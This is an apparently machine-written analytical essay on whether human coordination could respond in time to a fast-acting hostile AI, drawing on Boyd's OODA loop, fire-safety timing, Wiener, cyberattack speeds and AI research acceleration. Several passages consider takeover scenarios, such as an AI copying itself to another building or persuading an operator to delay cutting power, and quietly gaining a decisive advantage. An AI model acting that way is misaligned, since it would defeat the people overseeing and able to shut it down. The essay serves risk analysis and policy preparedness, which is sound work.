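# The speed of human institutions against fast-acting AI adversaries

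## The argument that human coordination would come too late

People protect themselves against new dangers largely by coordinating through laws, treaties and agencies, which usually take months or years to create. Some participants in the debate over advanced AI argue that this would be too slow against a hostile AI system that needs only weeks or hours to act, so the human talent for coordination would help little. The argument normally comes up as a reply in a longer dispute about humans and animals.

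### Gorillas, chimpanzees and people

The dispute starts from a comparison that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that became human, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the passage to describe the position people would be in if a system far smarter than any of them pursued goals at odds with theirs. Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that tigers and gorillas depend on humans for survival even though they are physically stronger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith calls this line of thought "suggestive, but far from airtight". He doubts that intelligence is clearly the best explanation of human dominance, and he notes that chimpanzees did nothing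 to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people build AI on purpose.

A common objection is that the animals lack the human ability to conspire. A speaker recorded by Big Think remarks that gorillas could save their species only by conspiring against humans, which they are unable to do. Humans can plan a defence, make threats and offers, and organise across continents.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) formalizes the bargaining part of this objection. In its model, a selfish superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. It trades when people can credibly punish theft. If people can leave for a rival AI, heavy theft drives them away and reduces the thief's future income. Even people with nowhere to go can threaten to produce only what they need to live on. Theft would then be unprofitable, so a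 patient AI has to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise have taken.

The reply starts from the fact that punishing, leaving and withholding all take time. It differs from the more familiar claim that a superintelligence would outwit everyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers in the AI-risk debate, records that claim as a chain: a much more intelligent being can predict and exploit people, so people can neither control it nor negotiate with it. The argument from speed doesn't require such a gap in intelligence, because even excellent negotiators might not have time to negotiate.

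One commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that AI cannot open up a second gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. Humans accumulate culture and chimpanzees barely do, but the commenter says a species either has this ability or lacks it, so "the only remaining distinction is one of speed." Another commenter thinks speed could be enough, and imagines that someone who woke for only one day each month, while everyone else carried on as normal, would be lost after a few such days.

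### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the reply runs as follows.

1. Coordination is the ability that sets humans apart from animals facing a stronger species.
2. Coordinating against a new threat takes a certain amount of time, the *response time*.
3. A hostile AI leaves a certain amount of time in which a response could still work, the *response window*.
4. The response window is shorter than the response time.
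5. Nothing that people decided beforehand would act in place of a fresh decision.

Therefore coordination would not help.

The response time and the response window both start at the first detectable sign of the threat. The response time lasts until an effective countermeasure is in place, and the response window lasts until the *point of no return*, after which no available human action would restore control.

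The conclusion follows from premises 4 and 5 together. Premises 2 and 3 only introduce the two quantities that premise 4 compares. Premise 1 explains why the conclusion matters. If coordination is what separates people from gorillas, then people who cannot coordinate in time are in the gorillas' position. Someone who thinks humans have other advantages, such as physical possession of the power stations and data centres an AI runs on, could accept the conclusion and be less alarmed.

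The premises also differ in what could make them true. Premise 1 is an empirical claim about animals and human history. The response time is also empirical, since there are records of how long past laws and treaties took, but people can change it by rewriting the procedures. The response window depends on facts about AI that nobody has yet been able to observe, and partly on choices, since a system with access to cloud computing and payment accounts starts from a better position than one without. Premise 5 is mostly a prediction about human conduct, and it holds if nobody prepares or if the preparations fail. Because institutions and their preparations can change, the argument could be sound in one decade but not in the next.

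### What people would be too late to prevent

Three terms for the outcomes at stake are easy to confuse. *Loss of control* is the broadest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses it for situations in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is extremely costly but possible, the point of no return still lies ahead and the response window is open.

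*Takeover* is a loss of control in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. It overlaps with what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, though people may stay alive and prosperous. Disempowerment can also happen gradually as people rely more on machines, with no hostile system involved, but the argument from speed concerns the hostile case.

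A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. An AI could hold such an advantage for some time before using it. The point of no return would then come before the takeover, perhaps without any visible sign, and a government that waited for the first open attack before responding would be too late.

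### The parts of response time

Response time has four parts: detecting that something is wrong, attributing it to a cause, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. (The American air force officer John Boyd described a similar cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) If the parts run one after another, the response time is their sum, and a delay in any one can use up all the time available.

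A house fire involves all four. The alarm detects smoke, someone works out whether it comes from a fire or from cooking, the household decides whether to leave, fight the fire or fetch the children first, and everyone gets down the stairs. Fire engineers routinely make the comparison in premise 4 by setting the "available safe egress time" against the "required safe egress time". Cleary (2014), in *Improving Smoke Alarm Performance*, uses this method to estimate the chance that people escape. The engineers' clock starts slightly later than the one used here. As Cooper and Stroup explain in *Calculating Available Safe Egress Time (ASET)*, the available time depends on when detection occurs and when conditions become hazardous, so a slow detector shortens it. Here the clock starts at the first detectable sign, so a slow detector lengthens the response time instead, but the shortfall is the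 same.

A comfortable safety margin can vanish without anyone becoming slower, as happened with house fires. According to *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)*, an account by the US standards institute NIST, the average time available to escape a flaming fire was 17 minutes in tests from the 1970s and three minutes in tests from 2004. Homes had acquired open floor plans, more flammable material and a lot of foam padding. A young family asleep at night may need about a minute and a half to get out, most of it before anyone starts walking, and an elderly family well over two minutes. With only three minutes available, differences that hardly mattered at 17 can decide who lives.

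Even when detection works, people can still respond too late. Cleary cites American statistics showing that, in fatal home fires from 2007 to 2011 in which a smoke alarm operated, a third of the victims were fatally injured while trying to escape or rescue someone. Designers cannot simply make alarms more sensitive, because that causes more false alarms, and NIST warns that people who tire of these ignore the device or switch it off.

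The response to a hostile AI might begin when a bank or a cloud provider notices activity it cannot explain. Investigators then establish that an AI system is behind it, rather than a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an ordinary bug, and find out where the system is running. Companies and governments agree on a measure, and engineers in several countries revoke credentials and shut machines down. Some of these steps can overlap, because people can act before they know exactly where the problem is. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that detection, containment and intervention need not come in that order, since containment may already be in place before anything dangerous happens.

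Premise 5 also has a counterpart in fire safety. Somebody decides to install a sprinkler when the building goes up, and the heat of a fire then sets it off without further deliberation. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that there would be no equivalent of a sprinkler against a hostile AI, or none that worked.

### Three things called speed

"Speed" has at least three meanings in this debate: how fast an AI acts, how fast its capabilities grow, and how fast it could gain power.

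Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) raised the worry about fast action before most of the field existed. It grew out of a lecture that Wiener, a mathematician at MIT and the author of *Cybernetics*, gave in December 1959. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it only after it had finished its task, too late for their criticism to have any effect. He compared them to a driver who sees the danger and brakes when the car has already hit the wall. He also retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. Wiener observed that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

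Wiener attributed the delay to detecting a problem rather than acting on it. He gave the example of a patient with ataxia, who can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, people may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late. The problem can arise even without great speed in absolute terms. In Wiener's other example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together.

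His machines, though, did what their owners had set them to do, too fast for the owners to correct. They were not hostile or trying to gain anything. He therefore advised anyone starting a process too fast to interrupt to make sure first that the purpose in the machine is the one they really want. That remedy has to be applied before the event, when premise 5 leaves no remedy available.

Wiener also touched on the separate problem of how quickly machines become more capable, reporting that a learning program for checkers could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction. Bengio and colleagues give the usual modern version of the argument, which is that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is rules that single out AI models for extra scrutiny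 based on the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which such a threshold may miss. Policymakers cannot solve the problem simply by acting sooner, since early action on thin evidence risks entrenching measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the same mismatch with a historical thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, with research sped up but human thought and institutional timetables unchanged. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. They suggest this is equivalent to a century with its normal technology in which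 everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The thought experiment includes no AI adversary, and the difficulty it describes does not depend on one.

Sienicki and Sienicki call the general condition "control lag" and write it as an inequality in which the interval between important changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess each change and respond adequately. They add that the inequality does not show that safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may hold the new system back until a response is ready. Control lag resembles premise 4 in form, but its deadline is the next upgrade rather than a point of no return, and missing it is usually much less serious.

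The speed at which an AI could gain power determines the response window in premise 3. To take over, an AI would need enough resources that its opponents could no longer overcome it. These might include computing hardware, money, control of infrastructure, weapons or human helpers. The speed at which it gains power can differ from the speeds at which it acts and improves. A trading program may place thousands of orders a second for years without gaining power over anybody, and a checkers program may improve enormously overnight and still only be able to play checkers. Coup plotters can seize a capital overnight even though they think no faster than the officials they overthrow. Evidence that AI systems act or improve quickly is therefore relevant to premise 4 only when combined with an account of how acting or improving would lead to power, and how long that would take.

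## Decision cycles and the advantage of acting faster

Military writers studied contests between a fast side and a slow side long before anyone worried about AI. The best-known theory comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), the air force officer whose four-stage cycle resembles the parts of response time. His theory is more complicated than its usual summary, which is that the side with the quicker cycle wins. That summary would nearly prove the argument from speed, since no parliament will ever go through its cycle faster than a computer, but speed helps only under conditions that many contests don't meet.

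### From dogfights to a general theory

Boyd flew in Korea at the end of the war and then spent six years at the air force's Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefing slides as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), reports that Boyd never lost his standing $40 bet, open to all comers, that he could start with a challenger on his tail and outmanoeuvre him for a kill in under 40 seconds.

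Boyd later worked with the mathematician Tom Christie to compare American and Soviet fighters at a range of speeds and altitudes, and found that the Soviet aircraft was more manoeuvrable in every pairing. Yet Hammond puts the kill ratio against Soviet-built MiGs in Korea at ten to one in the Americans' favour. One explanation is that the American F-86 had powered controls, so its pilot could switch from one manoeuvre to the next sooner than the pilot of a MiG-15, even though the MiG-15 did better in the calculations.

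Boyd called such switches "fast transients". According to *Fast transients?* (2010), a post on the blog Slightly East of New, aircraft designers had concentrated until the late 1960s on gaining energy, which means flying higher and faster. Boyd wanted a fighter that could also lose energy quickly, so that a pilot could slow sharply in a turn and make the attacker behind him shoot past.

In the briefing "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd extended the idea to war in general. He wrote that the way to win was to keep up "a faster tempo or rhythm" than the enemy, and ideally to get inside the enemy's cycle. His examples included the F-86, the German defeat of France in 1940, and Israel's 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe.

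In a dogfight, a pilot sees the other aircraft's wing drop (observe). He takes it for the start of a left turn, or perhaps a feint (orient). He chooses to cut inside the turn (decide) and moves the stick (act). The result changes what he sees next, and the four-stage cycle starts again.

Boyd's only drawing of the loop, from 1995, has many more arrows than this. He labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", and both feed back into observation. Other arrows, which he called "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation to observation and to action. They stand for what a trained person does without stopping to decide.

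Orientation is central to Boyd's cycle because it determines what people look for and which actions occur to them. It is the picture of the world that a person brings to events, and in Boyd's account it comes from genetic heritage, culture, past experience and new information. Someone with a bad picture can go through the cycle quickly and be wrong every time. In 1940, French commanders expected the main German attack to come through Belgium. Faster reports from the front would not have helped them much while they interpreted each one in light of that expectation.

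### Acting on old information

Richards (2020) points out in *Boyd's OODA Loop* that Boyd never defined "getting inside" an opponent's cycle. The closest Boyd came was to say that it meant observing, orienting, deciding and acting "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". The intended effect is clearer, though. By the time the slower side has worked out a response and carried it out, the situation has changed, and even a response that suited the earlier situation may no longer fit.

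A simple model shows when this happens. Let *L* be the age of the information behind a response at the moment the response takes effect. Let *D* be the time between one change in the situation and the next, counting only changes that would call for a different response. If *L* is greater than *D*, at least one such change has always happened in the meantime, so the response never fits the present. If *L* is less than *D*, it may still fit. For changes at regular intervals and an observation at a random moment, the chance that the response is still current is

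1 − *L*/*D*, when *L* is less than *D*, and zero otherwise.

The average number of changes that the response has missed is *L*/*D*.

Suppose a pilot needs three seconds to see a manoeuvre, make sense of it and get his own aircraft to respond. If his opponent changes direction every 12 seconds, his response matches the opponent's current manoeuvre three-quarters of the time. If the opponent changes direction every two seconds, it never does. Training that cuts the pilot's delay to two and a half seconds would not help against this faster opponent, but cutting it to one second would make his response match half the time.

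A cabinet that meets once a week might need two days to prepare a paper, up to seven days to reach the next meeting, and a day for departments to carry out the decision. The government would then be acting on information between three and ten days old, with an average age of six and a half days. In a foreign dispute that takes a new turn every 30 days, about 78% of decisions would still fit the situation, which is good enough. Against an adversary who changes the situation every day, decisions would be six or seven changes behind on average. Daily meetings would reduce this to three or four, and even a cabinet in permanent session would be three behind, because preparing papers and carrying out decisions would still take three days. Shortening one stage helps little until the total delay falls below *D*.

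*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how gathering better information can make matters worse in contests over what people believe. Opinions and rumours keep changing while a command staff deliberates, so an observation made at the start of the cycle captures only that moment. If the staff slow down to understand events better, the chance to act may pass before they finish.

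The two quantities also affect each other. Boyd wanted to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time", and an opponent whose responses keep missing becomes confused and takes longer over the next one, so *L* grows as the fight goes on. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, reads Boyd as saying that the real advantage came from disrupting the adversary's orientation, not from speed alone. On this reading, speed is one way to cause confusion, and deception is another that can work at any pace.

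### When speed is an advantage

The definition of *D* requires the fast side's moves to change something that the slow side's response depends on. If an opponent makes a thousand moves a second but none of them would alter the right response, *D* is as long as it would be if the opponent had made no moves.

The advantage of acting faster also depends on the slow side needing several moves. If the weekly cabinet needs five successful decisions in a row, and each has an independent 78% chance of fitting the situation, the chance that all five fit is below 30%. A delay that would be tolerable for one decision therefore becomes serious over several. A longer contest also gives the fast side time to confuse its opponent.

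A dogfight meets both conditions. Every turn changes the relative position of the two aircraft, which is what the other pilot is responding to. A pilot usually needs several good moves in a row before he can fire.

Acting faster does little to help the defenders in a siege, because the army outside only has to block the roads and wait for the food to run out. The defenders can change the guard every hour and raid the besiegers' camp every night, but this adds no grain to their stores. Boyd treated this kind of contest separately, as attrition, where firepower, protection and holding ground matter most. Speed becomes useful again if it changes the food supply or opens a way through the walls, for instance if raiders open a road or a bribed insider opens a gate before the garrison notices.

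A chess player with one minute on the clock against an opponent with an hour will make more mistakes and may run out of time. But he never has to respond to a position that has already changed, because his opponent can't move until he does. If players didn't have to take turns, a beginner who could make ten moves for each of a grandmaster's could win. Governments facing a hostile AI would have no rule about turns to protect them. They would be better off if they could impose something like it, by stopping the AI from acting while they think.

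In the last case, the defender needs only one decisive move. Suppose a hostile AI runs on machines in one building, and an operator can cut the power. Thinking faster does not in itself protect the AI, because the switch works whatever the AI computes. Speed matters if the AI can make the switch useless, such as by copying itself to another building or persuading the operator to wait, and one such move may be enough. *D* is then the time until the AI's first successful escape, and if nobody could recover from that escape, comparing *L* with *D* amounts to comparing response time with the response window. The outcome depends on a single race between the operator and the AI, rather than on the faster side repeatedly outmanoeuvring the slower one.

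### Criticisms of the theory

Critics often complain that the OODA loop does not describe how organisations behave. The British officer Jim Storr, whom Richards quotes, calculated that an army division's cycle should last at least 36 hours, because planning takes at least 12 hours and carrying out an operation apparently takes 24. Divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster than that. Storr concluded, "There is no OODA loop," because soldiers keep observing while they act and make decisions only occasionally.

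This is a good objection to drawing the stages as a circle, but a weaker one to comparing *L* with *D*. A division that adjusts its plan on the march is acting on information much less than 36 hours old. The same goes for an institution that can revise a measure while carrying it out. The comparison depends on the age of the latest information that can still alter the response, which can be much less than the length of the whole procedure.

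Other critics think Boyd's followers overvalue speed. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, says that a quicker decision may be a worse one, and that the best moment to act may come later. Hurrying also does more harm when the information is false. Richards agrees that delay can help, and mentions insurgents who deliberately slow a war down. He also cites a study of car makers, which found that a company shortens total design time by making decisions it never has to revisit. A legislature likewise loses time if it passes a poor law in a week and then spends two years amending it.

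Critics also doubt that the theory works above the level of a single fight. Daniels argues that a large force, unlike one pilot facing another, contains many people whose decision cycles differ in length and depend on one another. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* argues that strategy depends less on deciding fast than on finding and understanding the right problem. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies who opposes automating the cycle, reports in an article for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that scholars have called the loop too simple and abstract, and of little use in managing a nuclear crisis or a civil war. Johnson thinks these scholars overlook the orientation stage.

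Boyd's slides contain some of the best evidence that acting faster than an opponent does not guarantee victory. In 1918 thousands of German soldiers in small assault teams acted faster than their opponents and slipped through gaps in the Allied lines, but Germany still lost the war. Boyd admired the teams' methods, and he recorded immediate success for platoons, companies and battalions, followed by failure for corps and armies. The leading troops were exhausted, supplies could not keep up, and communications were too immobile for commanders to find and reinforce the successful advances. General Ludendorff also sent his reserves against hardened resistance, contrary to his own concept.

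In Boyd's defense, Richards writes that Boyd never claimed that going through a loop faster gave a decisive advantage, and Osinga (2007), in *Science, Strategy and War*, sets out to correct the same popular reading. They say that he cared most about adaptability, the ability to replace a picture of the world that no longer fits. Colin Gray, a British strategy scholar quoted in Commoncog's *Much Ado About the OODA Loop*, held that the loop can apply at the operational, strategic and political levels of war.

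The defence is only partly convincing. "Patterns of Conflict" explicitly recommends a faster tempo, and Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* acknowledges that Boyd was still describing the loop as a linear sequence in 1989, so the popular version simplifies something he did teach. A theory in which the better-oriented side wins is also hard to test, because anyone who loses can be called badly oriented afterwards. The narrower claim about old information is more useful here because it can be shown to be wrong in a particular case.

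### Prediction in place of faster cycling

White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks that the armed forces are already abandoning Boyd's cycle. When threats move faster than people can judge them, the decision step becomes the bottleneck, so designers remove it. A computer forecasts what will happen, gives the forecast a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a preset threshold. White calls this "predict-act". The advantage goes to the side that forecasts the opponent's move and blocks it in advance, even if its cycle is slower.

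People still set the conditions under which the machine will act, but they do so in advance. White's examples include the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome, which calculate where an incoming missile will be and fire at that point automatically. He would have commanders demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept a lower threshold for urgent defence. He also wants the machine to hold back by default when it is uncertain.

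In the terms used above, *L* shrinks almost to nothing because nobody deliberates during the event. But the system interprets fresh sensor readings using a rule written earlier from older data, and an adversary may have spent the time since then looking for a way round it. White warns that opponents can feed false signals to such systems and that forecasts based on past data miss unprecedented events. He also fears that two automated forces could trigger each other before anyone noticed a crisis. A reader's comment under his article, using Boyd's terms, calls the confidence score "calcified history" because people set the machine's orientation months or years earlier. Acting in advance removes the delay in deciding but leaves the risk of having misunderstood the situation. That trade-off is worthwhile against missiles, which follow known paths, but less clearly so against an adversary that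 nobody has met before.

### From pilots to legislatures

The comparison between *L* and *D* carries over well because it concerns the age of information, not reflexes. Legislators can shorten *L* with quicker reporting and shorter procedures, and can lengthen *D* by choosing responses that do not depend on what the opponent can easily change. For example, an order to block one account is useless once the AI has opened another, but a power to disconnect any data centre on request works whichever model is running there and whatever name it uses. Rules based on training computation are weaker in this respect, because developers can change how much computation they use.

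Orientation also applies to governments, and may matter more for them than for pilots. If ministers have never considered a hostile AI, they could spend the first day of an attack arguing about whether it is a software fault. Boyd's remedy was to put people with different skills through the same varied situations together, so that they understand events in similar ways and later need less discussion. Officials, cloud companies and power operators could do this in joint exercises long before an emergency.

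Boyd's answer to the slowness of large organisations is harder to adopt. He accepted that every level of command has its own cycle, and that the cycle lengthens as commanders try to control more levels and more detail. He therefore wanted superiors to state their goals and give subordinates wide freedom in how to achieve them, so that small units could work quickly within a slower general plan. A legislature can do something similar by giving an agency a purpose and the power to act. But Boyd warned that such freedom requires a common outlook, and his model was a German officer corps whose members had received the same training through long years of peace. Ministries, private companies and foreign governments have no comparable shared training, so each might use its freedom in a way that hinders the others.

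The parts of Boyd's work about making an opponent panic are the least useful here. A pilot wins by driving the other pilot into mistakes, whereas a legislature facing a hostile AI mainly needs to keep or regain control of machines, money and infrastructure. Boyd's cases also all involve human opponents, who freeze, quarrel and lose heart. White notes that neural networks are easy to fool with false data, so people might find ways to disorient an AI adversary too. Relying on that would be rash, and officials have more reason to worry about what fast, confusing events will do to them.

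## How fast AI systems act and where they must wait

A cabinet that acts on week-old information can cope with a dispute that changes monthly, but not one that changes daily. The pace of a dispute with a hostile AI would depend on how fast the AI could change things that matter, which differs enormously between tasks. Software can cross a network in seconds, while a chip factory takes about two years to build, however quickly someone designs it.

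### One model and many copies

Nick Bostrom defined "speed superintelligence" in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is a human brain emulated on a computer at 10,000 times its normal speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To such a mind, a cup that takes half a second to fall off a table would seem to fall for well over an hour. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the earth, so a message to the other side of the world would seem to take at least 11 minutes.

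Comparing how fast people and AI systems produce words is a better guide to their relative speed than comparing neurons with processors, as some people do. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and processors run through billions of cycles a second, but a language model needs a vast number of those cycles to produce one word. An ordinary typist types about 40 words a minute, while commercial models commonly write tens of words a second. At 40 words a second, a model writes 60 times as fast as the typist. That ratio overstates the model's advantage in finished work, because many models write long drafts for themselves before they answer. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, also spends much of its time waiting for programs to run.

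Copying probably matters more than the speed of any one model. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its hardware allows, with no hiring or schooling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Until June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the people's working time. By October the average had reached 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November follow-up report. For more than two-thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. These figures measure how long the agents ran, so they are weak evidence of how much useful work the agents did.

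A thousand copies of an AI system can probe a thousand networks at once, but they can't finish one job a thousand times faster if each step depends on the result of the last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well AI systems plan experiments, notes that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster of machines only allows more experiments in each round.

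### Seconds and minutes inside computer networks

The standard example of an attack too fast for people to stop is the Slammer worm of 25 January 2003, which involved no AI. The 376-byte program exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and every infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in total. At the initial rate, one infected machine would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but the worm's own traffic soon clogged the networks and slowed its spread.

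Nobody could have called a meeting in that time, let alone agreed on a response. But Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, and machines that had it were immune. The program only copied itself. The resulting traffic disrupted cash machines and airline flights, but the outbreak gave nobody money, weapons or lasting control of the infected machines.

Intrusions with a purpose usually take longer. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average "breakout time" of criminal groups in 2025, meaning the time between an intruder getting into a first machine and moving to another, at 29 minutes. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed on 2024, which implies about 48 minutes the year before. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds and that in one case data theft began within four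 minutes of entry. These attackers were human criminals, some of them using AI tools. An AI working alone might routinely match the fastest of them, but the averages don't measure that.

Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then hand over access to a second group, which might install ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The two groups now often agree terms beforehand, so the first can install the second's tools during the break-in itself. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the cases that Google's investigators at Mandiant handled in 2025, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* points out. Still, a hostile AI could use the same method and do the slow work early, before anyone was watching for it.

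Many intruders are in no hurry. Mandiant reports that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-term espionage and North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at the companies they targeted. Secrecy mattered more to these intruders than speed. If an intruder goes unnoticed for two weeks, it makes little difference to the defender whether breakout took a minute or an hour.

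### How quickly AI research is accelerating

All these figures may soon be out of date, because AI systems are taking over part of the work of improving AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These percentages measure what agents can do alone, not how fast they do it. The Rundown AI adds that researchers changed which tasks they delegated, and better choices may explain some of the improvement.

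The agents' success was also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

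Jaffe and Sherburn come closer to measuring speed. They gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, with at least two experts on each. The person or model designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everyone, ran them on a single chip. Each person or model could use up to 40 hours of chip time per problem. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached a comparable score with less than half the chip time. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

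The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. Measured against the experts' scores, it has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The speed at which models reach a given result is therefore improving much faster than the quality of their final results. The tasks also came with a clear score to aim at, and hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the efficiency of two models, though the test was too small to be conclusive. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by novelty and found none with a component new to the research literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, which weakens the evidence that this is a limitation of machines.

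METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

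*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. It also reports that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the result surprised at least one close observer.

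### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a much larger speedup than a doubling of pace at one company. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. In this scenario, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and the world comes close to accidental nuclear war more than once a year.

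At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

If technology advanced ten times faster, human thinking, learning and talking would not keep pace because they depend on the brain, and many institutions would still follow fixed schedules. History would follow the same course on earlier dates if everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts. Instead, a parliament elected for four years would face 40 years' worth of new technology before the next election. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore compare the situation to being awake for only 100 minutes a day.

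The Cuban missile crisis illustrates the danger, but it also shows how physical delays can help. President Kennedy's naval blockade gave both governments time to exchange messages, partly because ships cross an ocean slowly. Faster research would not have made the ships travel ten times as fast. A confrontation conducted through software might not include such a pause.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on growth rates. They estimate that models become about ten times cheaper to run each year and that the hardware available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these multiply the possible number of AI workers by 25 a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would therefore grow at close to the AI rate. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by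 the decade's end, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

One objection is that the calculation begins only when AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. Success on well-defined tasks may be a poor guide to whether AI can do this, and METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Another objection is that improvements may run out, because each round could produce a smaller one. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse give only about even odds that AI would improve its own software in a self-sustaining way. This objection does not undermine their conservative scenario, which does not assume self-sustaining improvement.

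A more serious difficulty is that research requires experiments as well as thought. If a laboratory can run only one experiment at a time, most of ten million extra researchers will be waiting their turn. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and advance quickly in mathematics and computer science even if medicine made no progress. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast about average progress. It gives less support to a prediction of rapid takeover, because if an AI needed its own supply of chips, a century of progress in mathematics would not provide it.

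### Where a fast mind must wait

A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. When half the project is waiting, even infinitely fast thought can only double its speed. When a tenth of it is waiting, the most anyone can gain is a factor of ten. A reader of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same reasoning to AI companies: if half of the work is not coding and nothing can replace it, unlimited coding speed at most doubles the output of code.

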